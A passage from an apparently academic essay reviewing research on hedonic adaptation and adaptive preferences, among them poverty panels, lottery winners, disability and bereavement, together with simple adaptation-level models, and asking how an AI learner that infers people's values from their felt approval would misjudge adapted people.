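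The draft paper uses the European Social Survey to try to identify the values behind people's plans. Respondents say how much they resemble imaginary characters, including one who thinks that people should be satisfied with what they have. The paper concludes that the economic crisis changed values in the UK, especially among the young and the economically vulnerable. But each round of the survey has different respondents, so the analysis compares groups and cannot show that any particular person's values changed. It also doesn't show whether people whose values changed felt any better about their lives.

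### Life satisfaction after falling into poverty

To find out whether people's feelings adapt, researchers need to repeatedly ask the same people about their lives. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, did this with almost 54,000 people in Germany, using yearly surveys from 1985 to 2012. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Clark and colleagues counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

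Researchers compared each person's ratings with the same person's ratings at other times, so that naturally cheerful or gloomy people would not distort the results. People just below the poverty line were 0.14 points less satisfied than when they were not poor. People whose income was half the poverty line were 0.35 points less satisfied, a drop about as large as the one after separating from a partner.

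Clark and colleagues then looked at 8,115 spells of poverty that began during the study, grouping them by how long the person had been poor, from less than a year to five years or more. People's satisfaction stayed roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points below its level before they became poor, however long they had been poor. If they had adapted, this gap should have shrunk over time. Satisfaction with income, housing and work even seemed to decline gradually.

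The main exception was women who had been poor for at least five years. They were still less satisfied than before they became poor, but by a smaller amount. This partial recovery came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suggest it may reflect recovery from widowhood. People who became poor when they lost their jobs also recovered somewhat, but probably because they found work again while remaining poor.

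This result could be biased if people who adapt well also escape poverty sooner, for example because they are better at finding work, which would leave mostly unhappy people among the long-term poor. Clark and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the shorter spells of poverty, and still found no sign of adaptation. Nor did ratings rise because people gradually used the scale more generously, a common problem in studies of adaptation.

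Clark and colleagues conclude that the "happy slaves" in their data were "not so happy after all". This is good evidence against the idea that anyone who stays poor for a few years will come to feel fine about it. It is weaker evidence about the people Sen had in mind. The analysis had to observe people becoming poor, so it left out those who were already poor when they joined the survey. Most of those it included could remember having more money, since becoming poor usually meant a sharp fall in income. Someone who has been poor since childhood has no such memory, and no earlier rating to compare with their present one. Poverty in Germany also means having much less than one's neighbours, which may be harder to get used to than hardship that a whole village shares.

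### How common contented deprivation is

The development writer David Clark (not the Clark of the German study) reviewed the evidence in 2009. LibreTexts quotes his conclusion that it "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument" and is not always easy to interpret. The German results are consistent with this. On the evidence so far, most people in hardship notice it and say so, and contentment among them seems to be the exception.

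Outsiders may also see adaptation where there is none, and LibreTexts describes three such mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against. An observer may blame a person's psychology when the problem is a lack of options, as when a mother keeps her daughter at home because the road to school is dangerous. They may overlook a trade-off, such as giving up an education to support younger siblings. Or they may not recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. However, Khader also documents groups of women whose preferences she thinks really are adaptive.

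The evidence that deprivation lowers aspirations is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people feel content. We should be less confident about people who have always been poor, because studies that begin when someone becomes poor cannot detect a change that took place in childhood. For people who became poor later, it seems possible to give up on a better life without feeling satisfied with the present one. A man who has been poor for four years may no longer plan to buy a home and still be unhappy with where he lives. A learner would then find out more about what he values from his feelings than from his plans.

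## How feelings return towards a baseline after good and bad events

People's feelings recover after many misfortunes, and the pleasure of good fortune often fades too. This is called hedonic adaptation. Poverty seems to be an exception, because people who fall into it seem to stay less satisfied for years. Hedonic adaptation differs from what happened to Elster's fox, because a person's feelings can recover while they go on wanting what they have lost. Someone who can no longer walk may be cheerful on most days and still accept a cure at once.

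### The adaptation level

The simplest account is that people feel good or bad about a situation by comparison with what they are used to. Let x be how good the situation is, and let a be the adaptation level, the reference point that past experience has set. The feeling, f, is the difference between them:

f = x − a

The adaptation level then moves towards the new situation. If it closes a fraction λ of the gap in each period, then

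next a = a + λ(x − a).

Suppose a man's life has been worth 8 for so long that his adaptation level is also 8. An accident reduces it to 2, where it stays. If λ is 0.5, his feelings change like this:

| Period after the accident | Situation (x) | Adaptation level (a) | Feeling (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |

By the fourth period he has lost seven-eighths of his bad feeling, although his situation is as bad as it was in the first. If a treatment then restored his life to 8, he would feel about 5.6 points of joy in the next period, which would fade until he felt 0, as he did before the accident. Here 0 means a person's usual mood, which might be 8 out of 10 for someone cheerful and 5 for someone gloomy.

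In this model, the length of a misfortune makes little difference to the total bad feeling. The adaptation level moves by λ × f each period, so a person's feelings over any stretch of time add up to the change in their adaptation level, divided by λ. The man's level can fall by at most 6, so the accident causes him at most 6 / 0.5 = 12 points of bad feeling, even if he lives with the injury for fifty years. If he is cured after he has adapted, his joy will cancel nearly all of this.

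The psychologist Philip Brickman applied adaptation-level theory to happiness in the 1970s. His idea became famous as the "hedonic treadmill", because people who run after a better life seem to stay in the same place. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on subjective well-being, gives the example that someone who eats caviar every morning should end up no happier than someone who eats cornflakes, unless the caviar eater has a more cheerful personality.

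The chapter argues that people also compare their lives with their ideals, and that satisfaction can fade for two reasons. People may raise their ideals as they get more, and so want more than before, as when a new phone in 2026 seems outdated by 2028. Their emotions may also respond less to something familiar, as when a new house stops being exciting, even though it may still be exactly the house they want.

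Ideals can also stay where they were, which would leave adaptation incomplete. We can model this by letting the adaptation level settle at a weighted average of the present situation and a fixed ideal. If the injured man gives three-quarters of the weight to his present 2 and one-quarter to his old 8, his level settles at 3.5, and he feels −1.5 for the rest of his life. With full adaptation he would return to 0, and with none he would stay at −6.

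### Happiness as a response to surprise

The adaptation level depends only on the past. If nothing else mattered, someone who learned on Monday that they would lose their job on Friday would feel nothing about it until Friday. Other accounts replace the adaptation level with an expectation and tie happiness to prediction error, the difference between what happens and what the person expected.

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they felt at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness didn't grow. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to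 chance.

Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with an equation:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × (sure rewards) + w₂ × (expected winnings) + w₃ × (prediction errors)

The expected winnings are the average payoffs of the gambles the person chose, and each prediction error is the actual payoff minus that average. All three terms are running totals in which older choices count for less. The average participant's forgetting factor was 0.61, so each choice counted 61 per cent as much as the one after it. A pound won five choices earlier had about 8 per cent of the effect of a pound won on the latest choice.

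Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list the weights from the scanner data as 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected winnings and 0.8 for prediction errors. If someone takes a gamble with an average payoff of E and receives R, this adds

0.35E + 0.8(R − E) = 0.8R − 0.45E

to their happiness. The more they expected, the less they enjoy the same payoff. But a payoff that they fully expected still adds 0.35 times its value, so happiness in this equation is not purely a matter of surprise. Taken literally, the equation predicts that people soon stop feeling a single win, while a steady stream of larger rewards would keep them happier even after they had come to expect it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to lasting changes by updating their expectations, but with these weights they would adapt only partially.

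The results held up well in larger samples. Rutledge and colleagues put a shorter version of the task in a smartphone app, where 18,420 people gave more than 200,000 ratings, and again earnings rose while happiness did not. FORRT's replication database lists a preregistered replication of this paper from 2021 that mostly confirmed the findings. But these studies used small prizes over a few minutes, and people may adapt differently to a large change in their lives.

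Later work also revised the account of which surprises affect happiness. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, but participants had to learn from experience which car won more often. Someone who thought their car had an 80 per cent chance of winning would have a prediction error of 0.2 if it won and −0.8 if it lost, whatever the prize. These errors explained people's happiness better than errors that included the size of the prize. Because the prizes were random, they carried no information about future races, and Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what people need to learn. Participants did consider the prizes when choosing a car, so a learner that relied on their moods could miss something they cared about.

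Daswani and Leike propose prediction error as a definition of happiness for artificial agents, leaving aside whether such agents feel anything. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and estimates V, the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Its happiness is

reward received + discounted new estimate of V − old estimate of V.

In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1 and the news lowers her estimate of V from 100 to 10. Ignoring the discount, her happiness is 1 + 10 − 100 = −89. If she had boarded the plane expecting it to crash, the news would hardly have changed her estimate, and she could have enjoyed the drink.

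When an agent only needs to predict a constant reward, a common learning rule moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward it receives. This is the adaptation-level model again, with the estimate as the adaptation level. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. Their definition of happiness does not explain why some people are usually happier than others, and their test of it on the smartphone data was inconclusive. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that used only the rewards.

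Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that people look for goals with a high expected prediction error, which is the value they would actually get from pursuing the goal minus the value they currently predict. Someone who has just learned to solve a maze predicts its value correctly, so the difference is zero and they look for something else to do. On this view, satisfaction with an achievement fades because the person has finished learning, so the fading is not evidence that the achievement was worthless. People can't easily raise the prediction error by persuading themselves that everything is wonderful, because their expectations would rise too. Gershman also considers a version in which people care partly about value itself, because they may still prefer a good situation to a bad one when neither surprises them.

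### Money and housing

Gershman's first example of hedonic adaptation is that lottery winners are not generally happier than other people. Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman reported this in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than those who had not won, and took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted this because ordinary pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning, while the pleasures that money could buy would become familiar.

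The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, but by less than one might expect. According to Replication Index, an influential 1984 review nevertheless described people with such injuries as no less happy than anyone else. The chapter also points out that the samples were small, the prizes were not life-changing, and nobody has replicated the study. Because the study surveyed people only once, it could not show that anyone's happiness had changed and then returned to its earlier level.

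A much better study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini's *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. It compared winners of large prizes with matched players, so that chance determined who got the money. The winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, and there was no sign that this advantage was shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. A learner that relied on people's moods would therefore detect less of the benefit than one that asked them to judge their lives as a whole.

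Asking people about their quality of life in general can miss a benefit of better housing that shows up when they are asked about the housing itself. Replication Index describes an experiment by Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), who gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families living in cardboard and tin shacks in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but this gain disappeared completely within about 28 months.

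Similarly, Germans who moved home remained more satisfied with their housing than before the move, but their overall life satisfaction barely changed. Replication Index suggests that people don't think of their house when asked about their life in general, because it is always there and rarely needs attention. The families in the experiment probably would not have agreed to go back to their shacks, but a learner that relied on general ratings might conclude that the new houses had no lasting value.

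### Illness and disability

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so they provide better evidence about disability than Brickman's comparison. Richard Lucas used German and British panels in 2007 to track life satisfaction before and after people became disabled. Replication Index reports moderate to large falls in satisfaction, with little sign of adaptation. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* describes recovery in such studies as slow and possibly incomplete, especially after severe disability.

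But many of the people in these panels were old, and their health may have continued to decline. In the adaptation-level model, someone whose situation keeps getting worse will keep feeling bad even if they adapt quickly. If x falls by 1 each period and λ is 0.5, f settles at −2. So an old person with a progressive illness might show no recovery, while a young person with a stable injury might recover well. We can't tell from the panels alone whether the older person has failed to adapt or has repeatedly adapted to new losses.

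Replication Index also discusses research by Bogart (2014), who compared people born with a mobility disability to people who acquired one later. Those born with a disability were more satisfied with their lives, and how long people had lived with their disability did not predict satisfaction. This counts against the simplest adaptation-level model, in which several decades should be enough for anyone to catch up. It fits better with the idea of partly fixed ideals, because someone who could once walk may keep comparing their life now with their life before. However, the two groups may also differ in other ways.

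Hope can also slow adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had received a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Some knew that theirs was permanent, while others expected surgeons to reverse it. Over the following six months, patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, but those with temporary ones did not, and ended up less satisfied despite their better prospects.

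Surgeons did not assign patients to these groups at random, so differences in their illnesses might explain part of the result. But it makes sense that someone who expects to get their old life back would keep comparing the present with it, while someone without that hope has a reason to set new goals. Because patients with the permanent condition were more content, a learner that relied on felt approval might infer that they preferred it, when presumably almost all of them would have chosen a reversible operation.

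How fully people recover also depends on the source of the difficulty. Replication Index cites a study in which mothers of children with Down syndrome had a lasting fall in life satisfaction of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while mothers of children with a cleft lip and palate, which surgeons can repair, were distressed only temporarily. Among people with spinal cord injuries, those who have lost the use of all four limbs are about as satisfied as those who have lost the use of their legs. Having enough money and feeling healthy predict satisfaction better than the extent of paralysis does. Philosophers dispute how far disability in itself makes a life worse, but some of the unhappiness in these studies evidently comes from poverty and poor support.

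### Work, partners and bereavement

A 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues covered 188 publications, with 65,911 people, on eight events such as marriage, bereavement and unemployment. It found that these events had very different effects on people's feelings and on their judgements of their lives. *Life events and personality change*, a more recent preregistered meta-analysis of 44 studies with 121,187 participants, found that events had reliable but fairly small effects on personality. The effects of events at work were larger and more consistent than those of events in people's love lives. This is some evidence that events can shift a person's baseline as well as move them temporarily away from it.

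Marriage is the usual example of complete adaptation. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review of panel studies by Diener and colleagues, which found that people fully adapted to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* describes a meta-analysis in which the death of a spouse, divorce and unemployment led to lasting declines in well-being, while the gains from marriage and childbirth did not last.

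Whether people return to their baseline after marrying depends on where researchers set that baseline. Replication Index points out that many German couples live together for years before they marry, so they already have most of the benefits of a partner when the study begins. Zimmermann and Easterlin found that single people became happier when they moved in with someone, and happier still around the wedding. They then returned to how happy they had been while living together before marriage, which was happier than when they were single.

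The chapter also groups participants in the German panel by whether they had a partner in each of three years. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was as follows:

| Partner in 2008 | Partner in 2012 | Partner in 2016 | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.27 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7.30 |
| No | No | Yes | 7.31 |
| No | No | No | 6.70 |
| Yes | No | No | 6.71 |
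| Yes | Yes | No | 6.36 |

People who have recently found a partner are almost exactly as happy as those who have had one all along. If people fully adapted to having a partner, the first group should be happier, so this suggests that adaptation is incomplete. People without a partner are more than half a point less satisfied, and only those who have recently lost one show an extra effect from the change. Happier people may find it easier to attract and keep partners, so the relationship may not explain the whole gap. Still, a learner that took the wedding year as its starting point would wrongly conclude that people gain nothing lasting from having a partner.

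Unemployment provides another test of adaptation. If people adapt to it, they should start to feel better while they are still out of work, and should feel unusually good when they find a job. According to Replication Index, people instead stay less satisfied while they are unemployed and recover when they find work, without a temporary boost. Some early studies found a lasting drop in satisfaction even among people who had found new jobs, but better-controlled research such as *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* (Anusic, Yap and Lucas, 2014) did not replicate this.

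PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* reports a German study in which unemployment caused relatively small and temporary falls in happiness. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two may be compatible. A study that follows everyone who loses a job will include many who soon find another, which the researchers suggest was easier in recent years than in the 1990s. These people would recover because their circumstances changed, with little or no adaptation.

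The largest falls in the German study followed the death of a partner or child. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery from a spouse's death takes about seven years and may remain incomplete. If half of the remaining sadness disappeared each year, less than 1 per cent would be left after seven years, so λ must be well below 0.5 for grief. Some widowed people find new partners, which makes adaptation look faster than it is.

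Studies that combine several kinds of event can hide the differences between them. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* found that misfortunes largely outside people's control no longer predicted a fall in life satisfaction in German data collected at two-year intervals. These misfortunes could include bereavement, serious illness and being the victim of a crime. Their average effect may be near zero even if some people never recover.

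### The feeling or the rating

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings that people gave on a scale. When a rating returns to its old level, the feeling may have returned too, or the person may have started to use the scale differently, which researchers call rescaling. Daswani and Leike raise this second possibility, suggesting that people might learn to associate different levels of happiness with "feeling happy", depending on their surroundings.

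Suppose a woman rates her life from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life she can imagine. Before she falls ill, the best life she can imagine is worth 100 units of feeling and hers is worth 60, so she answers 6. The illness reduces her life to 30, and she answers 3. Two years later, everyone she now spends time with is ill, and the best life she can imagine is worth only 50. Her own life is still worth 30, which is 60% of 50, so she answers 6 again even though her feelings have not improved.

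A learner that relied on her rating could go wrong in several ways, depending on what had changed:

| What happened after her loss | Her feeling | Her rating of her life | What the learner might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| She got used to it | Recovers | Recovers | The loss no longer matters to her |
| She began to use the scale differently | Stays low | Recovers | She feels as good as she did before |
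| Her circumstances improved | Recovers | Recovers | She adapted to the loss itself |
| She stopped thinking of it when judging her whole life | Low when she thinks of it | Recovers | That part of her life is unimportant to her |

A learner that could detect felt approval directly would at least avoid the mistake about rescaling. Asking people about a feeling as it occurs is one way to get closer to it. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied patients with kidney failure, who spend many hours each week attached to a machine that cleans their blood. About 50 patients and a similar number of healthy people carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their mood when prompted. Riis and colleagues found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis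 expected a much worse mood than the patients reported.

The dialysis patients rated their mood in the moment, without having to remember a whole week or judge a whole life, so it is harder to explain their answers as pretending to be happier than they were. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in mood between patients and healthy people. Patients might also use the rating scale differently, calling a moment very pleasant when a healthy person would call it fairly pleasant. The study is therefore good evidence that the patients' lives were more pleasant than outsiders imagined, but it can't prove that they felt the same as healthy people.

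Brain measurements might eventually help, since brain activity does not depend on how someone interprets a scale. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that helps process rewards, predicted the happiness ratings that followed. Activity in the right anterior insula rose and fell with the ratings as people gave them. These results suggest that the ratings reflected more than a choice of numbers. But they come from comparing moments within one session, and a person's insula response was unrelated to how happy they said they were with their life overall. The experiment does not show that the same activity would go with the same feeling before and after a disabling accident.

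Other researchers estimate rescaling by asking people to rate the past again. Suppose a man rated his life 6 ten years ago and rates it 6 today, but now says it was a 4 back then. If he remembers that time accurately, he now calls a 4 what he used to call a 6, and his life has improved by two points on his present scale even though he gave it the same rating both times.

Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik applied a model of this kind to old American surveys in their working paper *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2024). Average ratings of life in the United States hardly rose during decades of economic growth, which many people took as evidence of a treadmill. After correcting for rescaling, Prati and Senik estimate that well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians reported about as much life satisfaction during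 the war with Russia as before it, even though their well-being may have fallen.

The method depends heavily on memory, which an earlier study by the same two researchers gives reason to distrust. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) compared what more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France remembered about their past satisfaction with surveys from the time. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. The man who remembers a 4 might therefore have changed his scale, or he might be in a good mood and underrate his past. To tell which, researchers would need evidence of how he felt ten years ago that depends on neither his scale nor his memory.

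## What a learner infers from people who have adapted

Suppose a learner has exact data on how everyone feels at every moment, treats their felt approval as accurate evidence of what they value, and only observes, so it cannot yet influence anyone's feelings. It would still misjudge people who have adapted, because someone may feel neither good nor bad about an outcome for more than one reason.

### Two reasons for feeling nothing

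In the adaptation-level model, a person's feeling is the gap between their situation, x, and what they are used to, a. To allow for people who don't care about an outcome, we can add a number, k, for how much it matters to them:

f = k(x − a)

The earlier examples all had k = 1. Suppose the learner meets a woman whose life has been at 8 for years, and meets her again after she has spent many years at 2. Her feeling is close to 0 both times. She may not care about the difference (k = 0), or she may care a great deal (k = 1) but have adapted, with her adaptation level moving from 8 to 2. A learner that reads her values directly from her feelings will conclude that 2 is as good as 8 for her. This would be correct if she had lost a television channel she never watched, but not if she had lost the use of her legs.

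Many real people seem to fit the second explanation. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes colostomy patients whose moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. The researchers asked these patients to imagine they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months. In other studies, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government that measured welfare by mood might see no harm in a rise in paraplegia.

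One objection is that the patients may overestimate how much happier a cure would make them. Loewenstein and Ubel report a partial test. They asked people to think about how their own feelings had faded after good and bad events, and these people then gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation. But in a later experiment, the same exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. The participants seem to have cared about something besides their mood, such as the activities that a disability would rule out. They were only imagining these conditions, however, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the patients overestimated how much happier a cure would make them.

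### What the learner gains by watching the whole change

A learner that watches the woman's life fall from 8 to 2 can tell the two explanations apart. If k = 0, she feels nothing at any point. If k = 1 and λ = 0.5, her feelings follow the same course as the injured man's, starting at −6 and adding up to −12. Multiplying by λ gives

0.5 × (−12) = −6,

which is exactly the change in her situation.

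This works because λ times the sum of her feelings is the total distance her adaptation level moves. If she had fully adapted both before the change and by the end, that distance is the difference between her old and new situations. For other values of k, the same calculation gives k times the difference, which is how much the change matters to her.

In this example her first feeling is also −6, so adding up the rest seems unnecessary. The sum is more useful when a situation changes gradually. If her life gets worse by 1 in each of six periods, she never feels worse than about −2, but her feelings still add up to −12 by the time she has adapted.

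The learner needs the correct value of λ, however. If it wrongly uses 0.25, it will infer a loss of 3 instead of 6. It can estimate λ from how quickly her feelings fade, but only if her situation stays the same while they do. If she is also getting better treatment, her improving health will look like rapid adaptation.

Adaptation also has to be linear, meaning that people close the same fraction of every gap, whether large or small, good or bad. Suppose a woman closes a quarter of the gap after a loss and half of it after a gain. If she falls from 8 to 2 and later returns to 8, her feelings add up to −24 after the fall and 12 after the return, for a total of −12. A learner that assumes she always closes half the gap (λ = 0.5) will conclude that she has lost 6, even though she is back where she started. And if she never fully adapts, her feelings keep adding up for as long as she lives, so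 the sum has no final value.

Economists have applied a similar idea to real data. Kimball, Nunn and Silverman (2015), in *Accounting for Adaptation in the Economics of Happiness*, a working paper, used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They modelled the effect of each event on a person's mood as

permanent effect + temporary effect × e^(−δt),

where t is the time since the event and δ is how quickly the temporary effect fades. They then ranked events by their total effect over a lifetime, giving less weight to later years. A common method that assigns each event a single permanent effect had made unemployment look worse than a heart attack or cancer. Once Kimball and colleagues allowed for adaptation, both illnesses came out worse than unemployment. The common method had also found almost no effect from the death of a parent, because it missed a very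 large but brief drop in happiness.

If we ignore the discount for later years, the total of the temporary part is the temporary effect divided by δ, so multiplying by δ would recover the initial shock, just as multiplying by λ did for the woman. Kimball and colleagues rank events by the total, which can give a different order from ranking them by the initial shock. Suppose there are two losses of 6, and people adapt to the first with λ = 0.5 and to the second with λ = 0.25. The feelings add up to −12 for the first and −24 for the second. The second loss is twice as bad if bad feelings are what makes a loss bad, but the two are equal if feelings are only evidence of what somebody has lost.

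Whether to count the permanent part is also debatable. Kimball and colleagues report totals with and without it because the right choice depends on what happiness is. If happiness shows how well a person's life is going at each moment, both parts count. They also consider the theory in *Utility and Happiness* (Kimball and Willis, 2023) that happiness is the sum of a baseline mood and a short-lived response to news about how far the person will get what they want over their whole life. On this theory, the response to news of an event already reflects its lasting consequences, so including the permanent part would count them twice.

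The theory also explains why people's feelings fade when they still care. People react to news, and even a permanent change stops being news. But for the same reason, as Kimball and Willis point out, people's responses to news cannot show which society it would be best to be born into. Someone who has been at 2 since birth has had no change to react to, so their feelings add up to 0 and the learner cannot tell whether they care. Kimball and Willis rely on choices for such comparisons, such as those of migrants who leave close communities where they have high status to live at the bottom of the social ladder in a rich country. Such choices provide no evidence about people who have never thought of leaving or cannot leave.

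### Whether her values have changed

Even a complete record of the woman's feelings leaves a further question open. So far, x has been both her situation and how much she values it, but these can differ. Let u be the value that she now places on her life, so that her feeling is u − a. The learner observes only the difference between u and a, and two quite different histories produce the same feelings:

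| Period after the accident | Her feeling | If only her feelings adapt: u and a | If her values change: u and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 and 5 | 5 and 8 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2 and 3.5 | 6.5 and 8 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 2 and 2.75 | 7.25 and 8 |

In the first history, she always values her new life at 2 and gets used to it. In the second, her standard never moves, but she comes to value the new life almost as much as the old one, perhaps because she has found work and friendships that she would not otherwise have had. Her feelings sum to −12 in both cases. The learner correctly calculates a loss of 6 at the time of the accident, but whether that loss still exists depends on which history is true.

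A cure might help the learner tell whether her feelings had adapted or her values had changed. If only her feelings had adapted, returning to her old life in the fifth period would give her the same joy as the injured man, about 5.6 points. If her values had changed and she still thought her old life was worth 8, she would feel about 0. But many losses are irreversible, and even great joy would not fully prove that her values had stayed the same, since they might have changed back when the cure arrived. To rule that out, the learner must assume something about how quickly values can change.

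Any value of u fits what a person feels if we can freely choose the adaptation level, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that any reward function fits what a person does if we can freely choose the planner. Trusting her feelings was supposed to supply the missing normative assumption, but the learner now needs another one to connect her feelings to her values.

Even if the learner somehow discovered that her values really had changed, it would still have to decide whether to act on the earlier ones or the later ones, and it could not settle this from any fact about her feelings. If it assumed that only new information can legitimately change what a person values, then unless she had learned something relevant, it would treat her as having lost 6 and put great effort into finding a cure. It would thereby overrule a woman who has built a life around her disability and sincerely prefers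 it. If it assumed instead that a person's present values always take priority, it would also accept the values of someone who had learned through years of mistreatment to expect nothing.

### Who gets help and what counts as harm

These mistakes would affect what the learner recommends. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one person's circumstances have always rated 2 and they feel 0, while another person's have just fallen from 8 to 6 and they feel −2. A learner that sends help to whoever feels worst will choose the second person, who is still 4 points better off than the first. After enough time, both will feel close to 0, and the learner will have no reason to help either.

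A learner that maximizes approval does slightly better. Raising either person by 2 points would improve their feeling by 2 immediately, and by a total of 4 over time if λ is 0.5, so the learner would have no reason to favor either one. Many people think the worse-off person should come first, but nothing in the two people's feelings would lead the learner to that conclusion.

A programme might send a girl to school and so raise her situation from 2 to 4. There she meets children who live much better, and her adaptation level rises from 2 to 8. Her feeling therefore drops from 2 − 2 = 0 to 4 − 8 = −4. The learner infers that the programme has harmed her, although she is better off by 2.

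Adding up her feelings does not correct this mistake. If she gradually gets used to living at 4, she feels −4, −2, −1 and so on, for a total of −8. Multiplying by 0.5 gives −4, as though she had fallen from 8 to 4. The calculation works only if nothing but a person's own experience moves their adaptation level, and hers jumped by 6 because of what she saw of other people's lives. To get the right answer, the learner would have to know about that jump and add it back, which gives 6 − 4 = 2.

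Something similar may have happened in Kerala, if Sen is right that education and medical care made people there more likely to notice illness. The girl's unhappiness still matters, and someone designing the programme should try to reduce it, but it is not evidence that she was better off at home.

### When regret disappears

Sour grapes cause the same confusion for a learner that relies on regret. A fox that feels no regret at missing the grapes may never have wanted them, or may have wanted them badly and given up. If the learner observed him while he still wanted them, it will have seen a regret of 5. But it cannot recover that number from his total regret, the way it recovered the woman's loss, unless his regret fades by a known fraction in each period. It need not fade that way, since he might give up in an afternoon or over several years. The learner must also decide whether his earlier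 or present ranking should count, as it did with the woman's earlier and later values.

The colostomy patients still wanted a cure after their moods had recovered, so asking what they would give up for it revealed a loss that their feelings did not. The same question would not reveal a loss in the fox, who would give up nothing for the grapes.

| Person | Feeling now | Would give something up for the better outcome | Feeling if it arrives |
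|---|---|---|---|
| Never cared about it | About 0 | No | Little or none |
| Still wants it, but is used to going without | About 0 | Yes | Joy |
| Has stopped wanting it | About 0 | No | Hard to predict |

Kimball and Willis treat regret as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Some researchers argue that people choose badly when they accept a long commute, because commuters are less happy. Kimball and Willis reply that commuters may have goals besides their own happiness, such as paying for a better school for their children. To show that the commuters are making a mistake, a researcher would need to find that they regret the decision, or that they want to change it after seeing the evidence. This test is a sensible way to avoid telling people what they ought to want. But the fox would feel no regret, because he has adapted, and he might want to change his decision only if somebody could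 convince him of the real reason he stopped wanting grapes.

### Adaptation as an argument against learning preferences

Philosophers and computer scientists have used adaptation to criticise the broader idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers a system that does whatever a person's behaviour shows they prefer. He objects that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, that some of their preferences concern how others should live, and that preferences are adaptive. Drawing on Sen, he argues that deprived people may want less because they wrongly believe they are not entitled to hope for more. A system that acted on their preferences would use data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

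The system could instead follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel agrees that this would remove many errors, but the designers would have to correct what they observe, so the approach would be "no longer strictly empiricist". He adds that, on Hume's view, a fully informed person who reasons well could still want anything, including their own harm. A woman who knows exactly how other women live might still want less for herself.

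Gabriel's objection applies most directly to sour grapes and lowered aspirations, where people's choices adapt. It is weaker for the colostomy patients, whose choices would reveal what they care about better than their feelings do. A learner that relies on felt approval is exposed to both adaptive preferences and hedonic adaptation. However, people who fell into poverty in Germany stayed dissatisfied for years, so data about deprived people may be less compromised than Gabriel's wording suggests.

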